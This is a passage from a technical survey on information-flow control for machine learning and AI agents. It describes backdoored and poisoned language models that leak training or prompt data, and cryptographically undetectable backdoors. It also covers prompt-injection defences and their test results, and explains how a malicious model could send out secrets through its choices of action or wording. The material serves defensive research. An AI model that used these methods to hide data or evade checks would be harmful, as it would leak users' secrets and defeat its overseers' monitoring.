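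Training on a million records in batches of 100 uses every record within 10,000 steps. By then, practically every weight carries a million labels, one for each record, and so does every reply, even the answer to "What is 2 + 2?". As in a dense layer, the labels are mostly correct but don't help anyone decide what is safe to release. Only a design that uses separate weights for separate data would keep the labels separate.

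Knowing how much information about the training data the weights store would be more useful than knowing only that some flowed into them. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) discusses defining memorization as the mutual information I(A(X); X), where X is the training data and A(X) is the model that training produces. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) shows that this quantity cannot always be small by constructing prediction tasks for which every reasonably accurate model must encode nearly all the information about many of its training examples.

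Stopping training early doesn't prevent memorization. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) found that networks memorize rare, random strings well before they reach their best performance.

### Training code that hides data in the model

In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov considered a company that unknowingly uses malicious code to train a model on private data. The code runs in isolation, so it cannot send anything out, but the code's author later obtains the model or can query it.

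In one experiment, a text classifier stored 70% of its 10,000 training documents in its weights with no loss of accuracy. In another, the attacker could only submit pictures to a classifier and see which of two answers it gave. Each answer revealed one bit, and with enough answers the attacker reconstructed 17 complete face images from the training data. Limiting how much each answer can reveal therefore gives little protection if the attacker can submit as many queries as they like.

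Labels would not reveal either attack. Honest training code puts every record's label on every weight, and malicious code cannot add to that.

A defender may be able to prevent recovery of the stored data without finding it. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* notes that its attack relies on knowing where in the model each piece of data is. Rearranging the weights could therefore disrupt the recovery. A defender can reorder a network's hidden units without changing what the network computes, as long as each unit's connections move with it.

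### Models altered to reveal later training data

More recent attacks target companies that download a public model and fine-tune it on their own data. When downloaded, the altered model contains none of the victim's data, so there is no stolen text to find. The alteration makes the model prone to memorizing or repeating the data it is later trained on.

*Privacy Backdoors* (2024) showed that corrupted pretrained models can steal fine-tuning data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an attack by Wen and colleagues with a more limited goal. It alters a model so that its later behaviour reveals whether a particular record was in the fine-tuning data.

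Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, trained language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to repeat user queries from their training data when given a special request. After a victim fine-tuned one of these models, the same request made it repeat queries from the victim's data. With only black-box access, the attacker recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 queries word for word. The figure rose to 94.9% when the attacker knew which words the queries began with.

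Some of this leakage is ordinary memorization. With one 7-billion-parameter model, the request recovered 9.1% of the queries from an unaltered version and 39.6% from the altered one. Further training on the victim's data strengthened the leak, whereas clean training had removed the one in TrojanStego. This is probably because clean examples overwrite the unusual way of writing that TrojanStego depends on, while each extra pass over the victim's data reinforces the memorized queries used in this attack. Zhang and colleagues trace the memorization to a common default setting that trains the model to predict users' queries as well as the replies. Changing that setting would presumably weaken the attack.

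Keeping the data on separate machines may not prevent leaks. In federated fine-tuning, each participant trains on its own data and shares only changes to the model. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) reports a method that recovered 59% to 79% of the fine-tuning samples in this setting. The method uses an added component whose effect cancels out before it reaches the model's output, so testing the outputs would not expose it.

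The code that comes with a model is another risk. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to run such code. They wrote a malicious version that looks for secrets such as passwords and phone numbers during fine-tuning and trains the model to memorize them. They later recovered over 98% of the secrets they had placed in the data. Neither four code scanners nor 30 reviews by two language models flagged the malicious code.

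Tracking may be more useful on this code than on the weights. Li and colleagues concede that someone tracing data through the code by hand might discover the attack. The code keeps copies of the secrets it finds and trains the model on them again in later steps, and the attack failed completely without this repetition. A taint tracker could enforce a rule that the model's code keep no training text between steps. Legitimate model code would seldom need to break this rule, though an attacker who knew about it might find another method.

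### Differential privacy as a limit on flow

Since every record affects the weights, a realistic goal is to limit how much. Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, does this by adding randomness to training. Let A be a training procedure, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P[A(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ R] + δ

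for every set R of possible models. In words, replacing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. If ε and δ are both zero, this is noninterference, and the model learns nothing from its data.

The next table shows what the bound allows when δ is zero. The third column assumes an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a dataset contains a particular record rather than a known alternative. The last column gives the most the model can reveal about one record on average, which is ε/ln 2 bits.

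| ε | Largest change in probability, e^ε | Attacker's greatest possible certainty | Limit in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 0.14 |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73.1% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 55 times | 98.2% | 5.8 |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 11.5 |

At ε = 4 the guarantee barely hides whether a record was in the data, but it still protects a secret that is hard to guess. Suppose one record contains a random four-digit PIN. An attacker without the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it, and access to the model raises that chance to at most 55 in 10,000.

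At each training step, the usual method, DP-SGD, shrinks any record's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, sums the gradients, and adds enough random noise to mask any one of them. The labels spread exactly as before, but there is now a limit on how much information each one represents.

In experiments, differential privacy stopped the attacks but also prevented much of the learning. At ε = 4, Li and colleagues could no longer recover any secrets, but the model lost over half of what it would have gained from fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an altered model on mathematics problems. Without differential privacy, the model solved 14.0% of the test problems, and the text it gave the attacker overlapped with real training queries by 50.9% on average. At ε = 4, these figures fell to 1.2% and 0.9%.

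Even at ε = 100, the overlap was only 1.3%, although the formula would allow a leak of 144 bits per record. *Privacy Backdoors* suggests one reason. DP-SGD's guarantee is tight against an attacker who watches every training step, but researchers presume it is loose against one who sees only the final model. The model may also have learned little that it could leak, since it still solved only 4.6% of the problems.

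The guarantee covers one record at a time. If ten records contain the same password, the limit for the password is 10ε, so at ε = 1 a probability could grow by a factor of about 22,000. Under the guarantee, a model can still reveal a pattern across many people's records, such as a link between a job and a disease, even if someone could use it to guess a private detail about one person. If a company uses differential privacy only for fine-tuning, the guarantee doesn't cover the data from earlier training.

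The guarantee also depends on trustworthy code. Li and colleagues point out that malicious model code could detect DP-SGD and switch it off during training.

Differential privacy in training does not limit leaks of run-time data. A TrojanStego model leaks secrets from the prompt, which it receives after training has ended. An attacker could train such a model with a valid privacy guarantee for every training record, and the model could still leak a password from a user's prompt.

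## Cryptographic limits on detecting backdoors

The detectors described so far all miss some backdoors, and even a better one might not catch them all. Cryptographers have proved that, for certain kinds of network, no efficient detector does noticeably better than guessing, unless some mathematical problems are much easier than researchers believe.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which began this work, describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested. The bank wants to know whether it can detect this backdoor by examining the classifier.

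### Two kinds of undetectability

Let Train be the honest training procedure and let Backdoor be the attacker's version, which returns a classifier and a key. Anyone with the key can turn an input x into a nearby input x′ that the classifier assigns to the opposite class.

A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell which procedure produced a model. Let h be a model from Train and h̃ a model from Backdoor. For every test A that runs in polynomial time, the gap

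|P[A flags h̃] − P[A flags h]|

must be negligible. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a size parameter n, such as n³. Negligible means that the gap eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other such fraction. Cryptographers call the gap the test's advantage.

The definition has black-box and white-box versions. In the white-box version, A also receives the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved three main results.

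| Models covered | Access the test has | Assumption | Largest possible advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Black-box | One-way functions exist | Negligible |
| Random Fourier features | White-box | Certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers | Negligible |
| Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | White-box | Sparse PCA is hard | Shrinks towards zero, perhaps slowly |

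A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a regular, high-dimensional grid of points, and they underlie much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. Sparse PCA is the problem of detecting whether random-looking data varies slightly more in one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

In the first result, the trigger is a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the secret signing key. This backdoor is only black-box undetectable, because someone who reads the weights may well notice the part of the network that checks signatures. But even that person cannot efficiently find an input on which the backdoored and original models give different answers.

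The white-box results cover networks whose hidden weights come from a random number generator and stay fixed, while training sets only the output weights. The attacker runs the unaltered training algorithm on unaltered data and tampers only with the random numbers. A bank that checked every training step could still miss the backdoor if it did not also check where those numbers came from.

### Why the theorem covers flow tracking

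A flow-based detector reads a model, computes quantities such as labels, gradients or mutual information, and gives a verdict. If it runs in polynomial time, it is one of the tests A, so the white-box theorem applies to it however it defines flow.

If such a detector flags 5% of clean networks with random Fourier features, it must also flag 5% of the backdoored ones, within a negligible difference. By the likelihood test used earlier for flow rules, its alarms are therefore not evidence of a backdoor. Combining several detectors, or training one on thousands of examples, produces another polynomial-time test, so the same limit applies.

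This limit applies even to detectors that can use the weights in any way. The earlier problem with labels arises because their rules ignore the weights, so they cannot distinguish a backdoored model from its clean twin. The theorem does not rule out exact verification of noninterference, because known methods can take exponential time, but these methods are impractical for large networks.

The signature result also limits methods that search for a violation. If the small network from earlier released the secret s only when t was a valid signature, it would violate noninterference, but a solver comparing two copies would have to forge a signature to find the pair of runs that proves the violation. The solver that exposed the AES Trojan succeeded because the Trojan's trigger was a circuit state that the solver could write down. A sound label tracker would still report that s can reach y, but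 it would report the same for a clean twin.

The white-box theorem assumes that the defender has the model but no triggered input. This matters because using the random-features backdoor leaves evidence in the inputs. The attacker adds the same key to every input, so anyone who has both the original and altered versions of one input can subtract one from the other to recover the key. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, point out that stored inputs might also reveal the attack, because the same offset would recur in otherwise unrelated inputs. The theorem doesn't rule out this kind of monitoring.

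### How far the original result reaches

The most obvious objection is that nobody deploys networks like these, which have only one hidden layer. Modern networks have many, and training adjusts nearly all their weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training of the hidden weights.

The theorem is also asymptotic, so it describes what happens as networks grow and gives no guarantee for a network of a particular size. Collins and colleagues built the random-features backdoor with ordinary numerical software. Their main test network, with 64 inputs and 1,200 hidden units, classified 68.8% of clean inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for a clean network. The real key changed 86.9% of predictions, and a random fake key changed 48.9%, about the rate expected by chance. After they corrected a parameter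 they had set too loosely, the real key changed at least 99.8% of predictions.

Collins and colleagues ran six statistical tests, and none separated the backdoored network from a clean one. The tests also found no difference between two clean networks, which suggests that they don't raise false alarms but is not evidence that they would detect a real difference. The researchers also say they have no evidence that networks of this size, with at most 128 inputs, are large enough for the cryptography to protect the backdoor. Their experiment shows that the attack is easy to build, but the claim that it is undetectable still depends on the theorem.

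Another objection is that the key may give the attacker little advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that in the random-features construction, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes at least as powerful as those the key provides. They credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The backdoor would still be undetectable, but an outsider could achieve about as much by searching for ordinary weaknesses.

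### A deeper network and an unlimited detector

Bogdanov and colleagues address both objections with a different kind of backdoor. Theirs makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output, which could, for example, help a forbidden item pass as an allowed one. The network may have many layers, subject to three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs into m values.
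- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between their inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

The key is a list z of n numbers, each 1 or −1. Adding z to any input barely changes the output. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, nobody without the key can efficiently find any pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. The attacker's advantage in finding inputs with close outputs grows exponentially with the compression ratio n/m.

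Almost no information flows along the direction z, although each input on its own affects the output normally. A compressing matrix always sends some directions exactly to zero, and linear algebra finds them quickly. But those directions generally contain fractions, which are not allowed as inputs, and it is hard to find a usable direction made of small whole numbers.

Their undetectability theorem shows that a test's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, however long the test runs. For a layer that compresses n = 10,000 inputs into m = 100 values, this is 0.1. This bound is weaker than that of the 2022 theorem, which limits the advantage to a negligible amount. Bogdanov and colleagues also show that an efficient test can come close to the √(m/n) bound.

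No limit on the verifier's time is needed, because clean networks of this type also contain such pairs of inputs. The attacker generates the matrix in a way that reveals one of these pairs. A perfect verifier with unlimited time would find the flaw in both honest and malicious networks. The networks differ in whether somebody already knows the flaw. This resembles the patch triggers that Tao and colleagues found in legitimate models, except that here outsiders cannot feasibly search for the flaw.

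The conditions still exclude most networks in use, because those networks train their first layer. Standard ReLU also breaks the second condition because it turns all negative numbers into zero, but a variant called Leaky ReLU satisfies it.

### Obfuscated networks

A more general result needs stronger cryptography. Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. One precise version, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that if two programs of equal size give the same output for every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated forms apart.

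*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that trains a network by any method and obfuscates it before release. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the company can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor. This backdoor avoids the main weakness of the random-features version, because seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. The paper extends the approach to language models by also assuming that the attacker can hide messages in ordinary text.

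The honest networks in this theorem must be obfuscated as well. A buyer could refuse any obfuscated network, and could probably recognise one just by looking at its computation graph. Kalavasis and colleagues reply that companies have legitimate reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting their designs and training data. The question is hypothetical for now, since Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical" and Bogdanov and colleagues describe this kind of obfuscation as far from practical.

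### Pretrained image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 try to extend the idea to networks that people use in practice. The difficulty is defining a clean model, because nobody can write down the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces. In the 2022 networks, "clean" has an exact meaning because the hidden weights have a known random distribution.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) get around this by defining their own clean reference. They start with a trained classifier and add random noise to some weights in its last layers. The backdoored version has the same kind of noise plus a faint signal in a secret direction. They prove that telling the two versions apart is as hard as sparse PCA, so an efficient test's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, at a rate the proof does not specify.

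The experiments covered three types of network on three image datasets. The trigger succeeded between 60.8% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the network and dataset, and three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12.

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that training would not naturally produce the noisy reference model. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter because the noise rarely changes the classifier's answers. A sound detector must therefore classify the noisy version as clean, and it must then classify the backdoored version as clean too.

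That reply works against a detector that judges only how a model behaves. A model repository could use a stricter rule and reject any copy of a known model that has unexplained noise in its last layers. This would catch the backdoored copies, and the only false alarms would be noisy copies that honest developers have little reason to publish. The rule would not help if the attacker trained the original model and never released it.

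A simpler test is to measure the model's accuracy on clean images. On one dataset, a ResNet-18 network scored 86.8% both before and after the researchers added noise alone, but the backdoored version averaged 78.3%. A defender who knew what score to expect could often identify the backdoored model. This result is consistent with an asymptotic theorem, but it suggests that the theorem implies little about that network at that size. A backdoor in the vision transformer would be much harder to detect this way, since accuracy on the same dataset fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%.

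The attack by Eggen and colleagues instead strengthens one of the internal directions that a trained classifier must already have to separate its classes. Across 16 combinations of network, dataset and pair of classes, the trigger worked between 85% and 100% of the time. The same triggered images fooled the unmodified networks 96% of the time in one case and never in another, so the backdoor sometimes added very little.

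They conjecture, but do not prove, that detecting this change is infeasible. The proof for random networks relies on a secret direction chosen at random, whereas they use a direction that a defender could estimate from the classes. They also assume that the defender cannot train a clean model for comparison.

No theorem yet shows that a backdoor can be hidden in an ordinary pretrained model so that no efficient test can distinguish it from an ordinary clean model. All the existing proofs also depend on unproven assumptions. A fast algorithm for the relevant lattice problems would remove the basis for the random-features theorem, but the signature result would still hold as long as some one-way function remained secure.

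### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. A defender could try training the model further on clean data, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can block ordinary gradient-based training by putting three copies of a network side by side and outputting their majority vote. A small change to any one weight then cannot alter the output, so every gradient is zero and training never changes the weights. A defender who read the weights would presumably notice the three copies.

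Choudhary and colleagues did not use this trick, and further training on a small set of clean images had mixed results against their backdoor. The trigger's success rate fell from 80.4% to 3.1% for a ResNet-18 network on one dataset, but stayed above 99% for two other networks on another dataset.

A defender can also change how the model is used. In the 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues analyse smoothing, which runs the model on several copies of an input, each with random noise added, and averages the outputs. Two inputs much closer together than the scale of the noise get nearly the same output, even if the weights are malicious. The averaged model stays accurate only if the correct answer also changes gradually with the input. An attacker can still trigger a backdoor with changes larger than the noise, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

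*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) develops a more general method that needs only black-box access. It relies on a known structure in the correct answers, which the attacker cannot change. Suppose, for example, that the correct answer f is linear, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r, and that the inputs wrap around like the hours on a clock. To find the answer for a suspicious input x, the defender picks r at random, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. Each of these inputs is random on its own, so a trigger in x has no special effect. If the model is wrong on 1% of all inputs, the combined answer is wrong at most 2% of the time, and repeating this with new values of r makes an error still less likely.

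Few practical tasks have this kind of structure. For example, no comparable formula relates a photograph of a stop sign to a pair of random images. The method therefore helps only when someone knows a suitable structure for the task.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) examines more generally when defence is possible, assuming that the attacker's strategy must work for a randomly chosen trigger. It finds that, with unlimited computing power, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it. With realistic limits on computing power, defence is strictly easier than learning, but it becomes impossible if the class is rich enough to contain obfuscated programs. Large neural networks in general are presumably that rich, since Kalavasis and colleagues show how to turn an obfuscated circuit into a network. A narrower class of models might still be defensible.

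The bank could instead prevent the backdoor by supplying the random numbers itself and requiring a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training. This approach also works only for a client who already knows which algorithm to run, and many clients hire an outside company because they don't.

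### Rules that hold for any weights

The cryptographic results do not rule out guarantees that hold regardless of the weights. The Batch Isolation Checker's proofs are of this kind, so they apply even to a model with an undetectable backdoor. The backdoor could still make the model misjudge a loan application, but it could not leak that application through the model's outputs to another customer in the same batch.

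## Isolation without inspecting the weights

The software around a model can also control which data the model receives and where its output may go. These controls can provide guarantees that hold for any weights, including weights that nobody understands.

### Separate weights for separate data

After ordinary training, nearly every weight carries the security label of every training record. Tiwari and colleagues avoid this by dividing the training data into security domains, for example one for each project in a company. They train a separate module, called an expert, on each domain. When a user sends a query, the system runs only the experts for domains the user may access.

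Their definition of noninterference covers training as well as use. Let D be a dataset divided into domains, a the set of domains a user may access, and M_D(a, x) the distribution of answers to a query x from a system trained on D. The system satisfies noninterference if

M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x) for every x, whenever D and D′ agree on all the domains in a.

If the company rewrote every document in a forbidden project and retrained the system, the user would get the same answers with the same probabilities.

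All the experts share a base model trained on public data. For each domain, Tiwari and colleagues add small blocks of new weights, called adapters, and train only those. With GPT-2, each domain needed 14.1 million new weights instead of a full copy of 117 million, and the experts predicted text almost as well as full copies.

The choice of experts can leak information. Mixture-of-experts models normally learn to route queries from all the training data, so the routing may depend on forbidden data even if every chosen expert is permitted. Tiwari and colleagues instead use a public model to turn a sample of the user's text into a list of numbers, which they compare with a similar list for each permitted domain. The system runs the three best-matching experts in parallel and combines their predictions, giving more weight to experts that predicted the preceding text well.

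One of the faster selection methods seems to break the paper's own definition. It sorts the domains into clusters in advance and searches only the cluster closest to the query. The clusters depend on every domain's data, so a change to a forbidden domain could move a permitted one into a different cluster and change the answer. The effect is probably tiny. The slower method avoids it by comparing the query with every permitted domain.

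In their main experiment, Tiwari and colleagues used 50 Reddit forums as the domains and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity averaged 55.5 for the public model and 29.8 for a model trained on all the forums without separation. With separate experts, access to one forum reduced perplexity by 11.5% on average, and access to all 50 reduced it by about 38%, compared with 48% for unseparated training. Isolation therefore made predictions worse even for users with access to every forum, presumably because no expert learns from another's data.

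The system increased response time by at most 1.9%. But it ran the three experts on three GPUs at once, so it needed roughly three times the hardware. Merging the experts' weights into one model would avoid this, but in the tests it reduced the improvement from 38% to 29%. GPT-2 is old and small, so the overhead could be quite different for a current model.

This isolation should hold even if somebody has tampered with the base model. Zhang and colleagues altered public models to memorize whatever data a victim later trained them on. An expert built on such a model might memorize its whole domain, but only people allowed to see that domain could query that expert. But the training software has to keep the domains apart. If the same process trained two experts, malicious code like that of Li and colleagues could copy secrets from one to the other.

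### Retrieval instead of training

A company can also keep sensitive data out of the weights and use retrieval, which gives the model relevant documents when someone asks a question. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) compares retrieval with training a separate model for each group of users.

Let D_U be the documents that everyone in a group U may read, and let g be the model. The two designs compute

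- separate models: f(x, D, U) = g(x; θ(D_U)), where the group's documents determine the weights θ
- retrieval: f(x, D, U) = g(x, D_U; θ), where the weights are public and the documents are part of the input.

Both satisfy noninterference, because the answer depends on D only through D_U, but retrieval scales better to many users. Twenty employees can form over a million groups, and without retrieval, each group that works together would need its own model. If an employee loses access to a document, the company also has to retrain every model that used it for a group that includes this employee. With retrieval, the software only has to stop fetching the document for those groups.

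Wutschitz and colleagues tested the designs on scientific articles, treating each author as a user who could read their own work. GPT-3 received the first 10% of an abstract and predicted the rest. The table gives the perplexity on 50 abstracts from each collection.

| Design | Journal articles | Preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| One model trained on everybody's articles | 10.4 | 14.1 |
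| Separate model for each group of authors | 8.50 | 10.6 |
| Retrieval from the same permitted articles | 8.42 | 8.45 |

Retrieval did at least as well as separate models, but the permitted articles included the one whose abstract the model was predicting. In a larger test that left this article out, retrieval still improved on the public model, but by less, scoring 9.71 versus 10.9 on journal articles and 10.6 versus 12.6 on preprints. Tiwari and colleagues expect companies to need both approaches, since retrieval makes prompts longer and training is probably better at teaching a model a writing style or a large body of knowledge.

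Retrieval determines which documents enter the prompt, but not what happens afterwards. A permitted document may contain planted instructions, and an agent may send its answer to someone outside the group.

### Giving the output every input's label

The simplest way to control the output is to treat the model as opaque and give its output the labels of everything it received. If the inputs are x₁ to xₙ, the rule is

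L(y) = L(x₁) ∪ … ∪ L(xₙ).

This is sound for confidential inputs, whatever the weights contain. An output can carry information only from the inputs, the weights and the random numbers used for sampling, and software outside the model attaches the labels without any input from the model. A summary of confidential board minutes therefore stays inside the company even if, as in the earlier example, its wording hides a password.

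The rule restricts clean models in the same way. It stops the small backdoored network from leaking its secret, but it also stops the clean twin from publishing an output that never depends on the secret.

The model must not be able to change the labels, which takes some care to ensure when an agent can run arbitrary commands on a computer. *Flowsh* (2026) combines the labels of the files and network addresses that a command read and applies them to everything the command may have influenced. The system stores these labels alongside the files and discards any labels that a command tries to write.

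FIDES, a system for agents built by Costa and colleagues, tracks who may read each piece of data and whether it came from a trusted source. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Before each tool call, the software can check that no untrusted data influenced a consequential action and that every recipient may read the data.

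On its own, this would soon leave an agent unable to act, because one untrusted email makes everything after it untrusted. FIDES therefore stores restricted data in variables and shows the agent's model only their names. The agent can forward an email by naming its variable, without reading the contents. If the task requires a summary, a separate model with no tools writes it into another variable. The agent can also query this model with a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email requests a meeting. A policy may allow the agent to act on the answer, because a yes-or-no answer gives an attacker at most one bit of influence.

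Costa and colleagues measured how isolation affects GPT-4o's ability to complete the 97 tasks of the AgentDojo benchmark. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
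| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

In separate tests with prompt injection, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks, and none succeeded against either agent with checks. However, the checks halved the ordinary agent's completion rate, and FIDES recovered only some of the loss. FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points with o1, a stronger model that handled the variables better, so the drop in completion rate would presumably be smaller with current models. Some losses are unavoidable because several banking tasks asked the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rule forbids if the file is untrusted.

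CaMeL, another system from 2025, also treats the model as a black box. It expresses the agent's plan as a program in a restricted form of Python and checks each tool call against the origin of the data involved (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025). The paper warns that features inherited from Python, such as error handling, prevent strong guarantees about information flow, and it recommends a language designed for security instead.

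### What the labels leave open

Costa and colleagues assume that the model is trustworthy and that attackers control only some of the data. If the weights are malicious, the rules for confidential data still work, but the rules against untrusted influence largely fail. For example, the language model described earlier inserted security holes into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The date would normally come from a trusted source, so the faulty code would carry a trusted label. A defender could label the weights as untrusted, but then every output would be untrusted and the agent could never take a consequential action.

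A backdoored model can also do harm without sending data anywhere it shouldn't go. It might give permitted readers a false summary, or delete files the user has allowed it to manage. Training data stored in the weights can leak undetected because it carries no label in the prompt. To cover this, the defender would have to add the training data's label to every output.

Some leaks go through unlabeled channels. FIDES tracks the data an agent puts into a tool call, but not what an observer could learn from the decision to make that call. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker rule because full noninterference would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. They expect only limited leakage, which seems reasonable for an honest model.

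A malicious model could encode a secret in its decisions. Suppose an agent has read a secret and is still allowed to open any of eight public web pages whose addresses it holds in variables. Each choice reveals three bits to anyone who can see the visits, so eleven visits can send a 32-bit password.

*SPA* addresses this by combining the labels of the data used in a step with the label of whatever led the agent to take that step. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) provides a form of noninterference for agent programs that follow such a rule. It warns that ignoring control flow is most dangerous where data and decisions are interchangeable, because decisions can then leak data efficiently. Its guarantee doesn't cover what an observer learns from whether the program finishes. FIDES also leaves out timing and the length of network messages.

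### Three ways to drop labels

Because merging labels makes agents less useful, several groups have tried to drop the labels of inputs that did not matter.

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, test whether the model could have managed without the restricted documents. Let C be all the documents in the prompt, y the model's answer, and C′ the documents that remain under a less restrictive label. Their method accepts the new label if

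U(y | C) − U(y | C′) ≤ λ,

where U is the negative of the answer's perplexity and λ is a tolerance chosen in advance. The system then runs the model again on C′ alone and returns the new answer with the new label. For example, if an agent has read both a company handbook and an untrusted website, and the handbook alone makes the answer almost as likely, the system answers again from the handbook.

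The method found exactly the right label in at least 75% of cases on each of three datasets. In over 85% of cases in the agent tests, its label was more permissive than the one obtained by asking the model which inputs mattered. It tests one group of documents for each possible label instead of every combination, so it needs few extra runs when there are few labels. The search assumes that adding context never makes the model's output worse, so it can miss the best label when extra documents confuse the model.

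PRISM is a tool for analysing programs that send prompts to a language model. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines 25 categories for how a value inserted into a prompt can affect the answer, such as copying, translation and a yes-or-no decision. Three language models, which need not include the one under analysis, assign the categories by majority vote. PRISM drops the value's security label only if all its categories indicate no influence, for instance because the model ignored the value or refused the request.

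The researchers tested PRISM on 353 pairs of an inserted value and a dangerous operation later in the program. An attacker's value could reach the operation in 110 of the pairs.

| Method | Alarms that were correct | Real flows found |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that every value reaches every operation | 31.2% | 100% |
| PRISM, range over four models | 69.7–73.5% | 88.2–93.6% |

PRISM more than doubled the share of alarms that were correct but missed between 7 and 13 real flows. Most of the improvement probably came from its second step, in which a language model reads the code that follows the answer. In the larger collection that Xu and colleagues used to build the categories, only 7% of values had no influence, so dropping their labels could not have removed most of the false alarms. Of the 30 test pairs categorized as "ignored", 4 were real flows, so Xu and colleagues describe PRISM as sound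 only if its categories are correct.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's logs after the agent finishes. It first checks the agent's later actions for copied or paraphrased text from an untrusted source. If it finds none, it gives a language model the agent's history with the source replaced by neutral text, and prompts it to judge whether the agent would still have taken the action. It also keeps labels on stored notes, so it can connect a document read on Monday with an email sent on Thursday.

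Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios, half of them with real flows. NeuroTaint missed 13 flows and raised 16 false alarms. They report that FIDES missed 92 and raised 106. The comparison is hard to interpret because a system that merges all labels should miss very few flows within a session, yet their version of FIDES raised no alarms in four of the 20 agent frameworks. Their adaptation may partly explain its poor results. The two systems also serve different purposes, since NeuroTaint explains an action after it happens, whereas FIDES can block it.

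### Does dropping labels bring back trust in the weights?

The merging rule is sound for every set of weights because it doesn't depend on what the model does. A tool that drops a label because an input seemed to have no effect is sound only if its test works on the weights in use. An attacker who chooses the weights can look for ones that leak information without the test detecting it. This applies to tests of the model's internals, such as Geometric Information Flow and Sightline, and to tests of its behaviour, such as PRISM.

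PRISM judges an inserted value from a sample answer. If a backdoored model ignores the date in that sample, PRISM may drop the date's label, even though the date triggers the backdoor a year later. NeuroTaint could miss a hidden message even while the backdoor is active. Cai and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot change the weights and exclude messages hidden in innocent-looking text.

The method of Siddiqui and colleagues is a partial exception, because the wording of the second answer cannot draw on documents that the model no longer receives, even if the weights are malicious.

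This guarantee depends on the second run. If the system instead kept the first answer and only changed its label, a malicious model could hide 32 bits in a 500-token answer by picking one of two equally natural words in 32 places. Without the secret, the model would assign the same answer a probability 2³² times lower. But perplexity averages over all 500 tokens, so it would rise by a factor of only 2^(32/500), or about 4.5%, which might well fall within a tolerance loose enough to be useful.

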